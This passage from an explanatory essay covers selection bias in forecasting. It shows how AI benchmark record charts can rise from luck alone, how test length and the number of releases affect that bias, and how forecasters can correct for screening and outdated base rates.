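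How serious the problem is also depends on the kind of decision. An AI company that has scored a thousand training ideas can measure how much they vary, so it has little reason to guess. A funder considering an entirely new approach to AI safety has no comparable set of scored ideas, and Smith is probably right that a corrected estimate to two decimal places would be misleading there. GiveWell looked for a way to build a general correction into its models and found nothing promising, so it relies on closer scrutiny instead. It already multiplies the main effect in the worm-treatment study by 0.13, and adding a general correction would partly correct the same error twice.

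### Trends drawn through record-holders

Forecasts about AI as a whole often start from a chart of the best score so far on some test. A model appears on such a chart only if it beat every earlier one, and this screening means the line can rise even if models aren't improving.

Suppose developers release four models in one year and sixteen in the next, all equally good. On average, the best score will be 1.03 standard deviations above the models' true level in the first year and 1.77 in the second. If luck gives test scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will rise by about 1.5 points even though the models have not improved.

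The record can rise even if the number of releases per year stays the same. A record never falls, so if developers release four equally good models every year, the record after four years is the best of sixteen scores. On average, the record is 1.03 standard deviations above the models' true level after one year, 1.42 after two, 1.63 after three and 1.77 after four.

De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse how this bias depends on test length. For equally good models, the overstatement in the winner's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test four times as long halves it. Real differences between the models can only reduce the amount by which the leader's score is expected to exceed the best model's true level. A winner's record is therefore least trustworthy when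 the test is short and many competitors are close in ability.

But luck of this kind adds less each year in the example, and even the best of a thousand equally good models would score on average only 3.2 standard deviations above their true level, or about 6.5 points on that test. A rise of 50 points must have another cause, such as better models or training aimed at the test.

When models differ in quality, testing more of them also raises the record score because a better model is more likely to be among them, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. A forecaster predicting how good the best available model will be can reasonably include this gain. A forecaster asking whether typical new models are improving should fit the trend to every release, or to models chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on their scores, such as each company's first release of the year. In both cases, retesting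 the old and new record-holders on fresh questions would show how much of the rise was luck.

A forecaster who heeds these warnings can overcorrect and underestimate new systems. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts on the future of AI, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was probably underestimating progress. Selection effects are a reason to distrust a particular record, but not a reason to assume that new systems will perform like old ones.

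The same mistake is possible with a single candidate, because the group's average may have moved since anyone last measured it. If better tools have raised the average quality of new ideas from 0 to 1, the forecast for the survivor with scores of 2.48 and 1.0 should be 1.49 instead of 1.16. With only the screen score, the outdated average would cause a larger error, giving a forecast of 1.24 instead of 1.74. In a field that changes within months, a small group of recent candidates will therefore often provide a better base rate than a large group of old ones, even though the small group's average is less certain.
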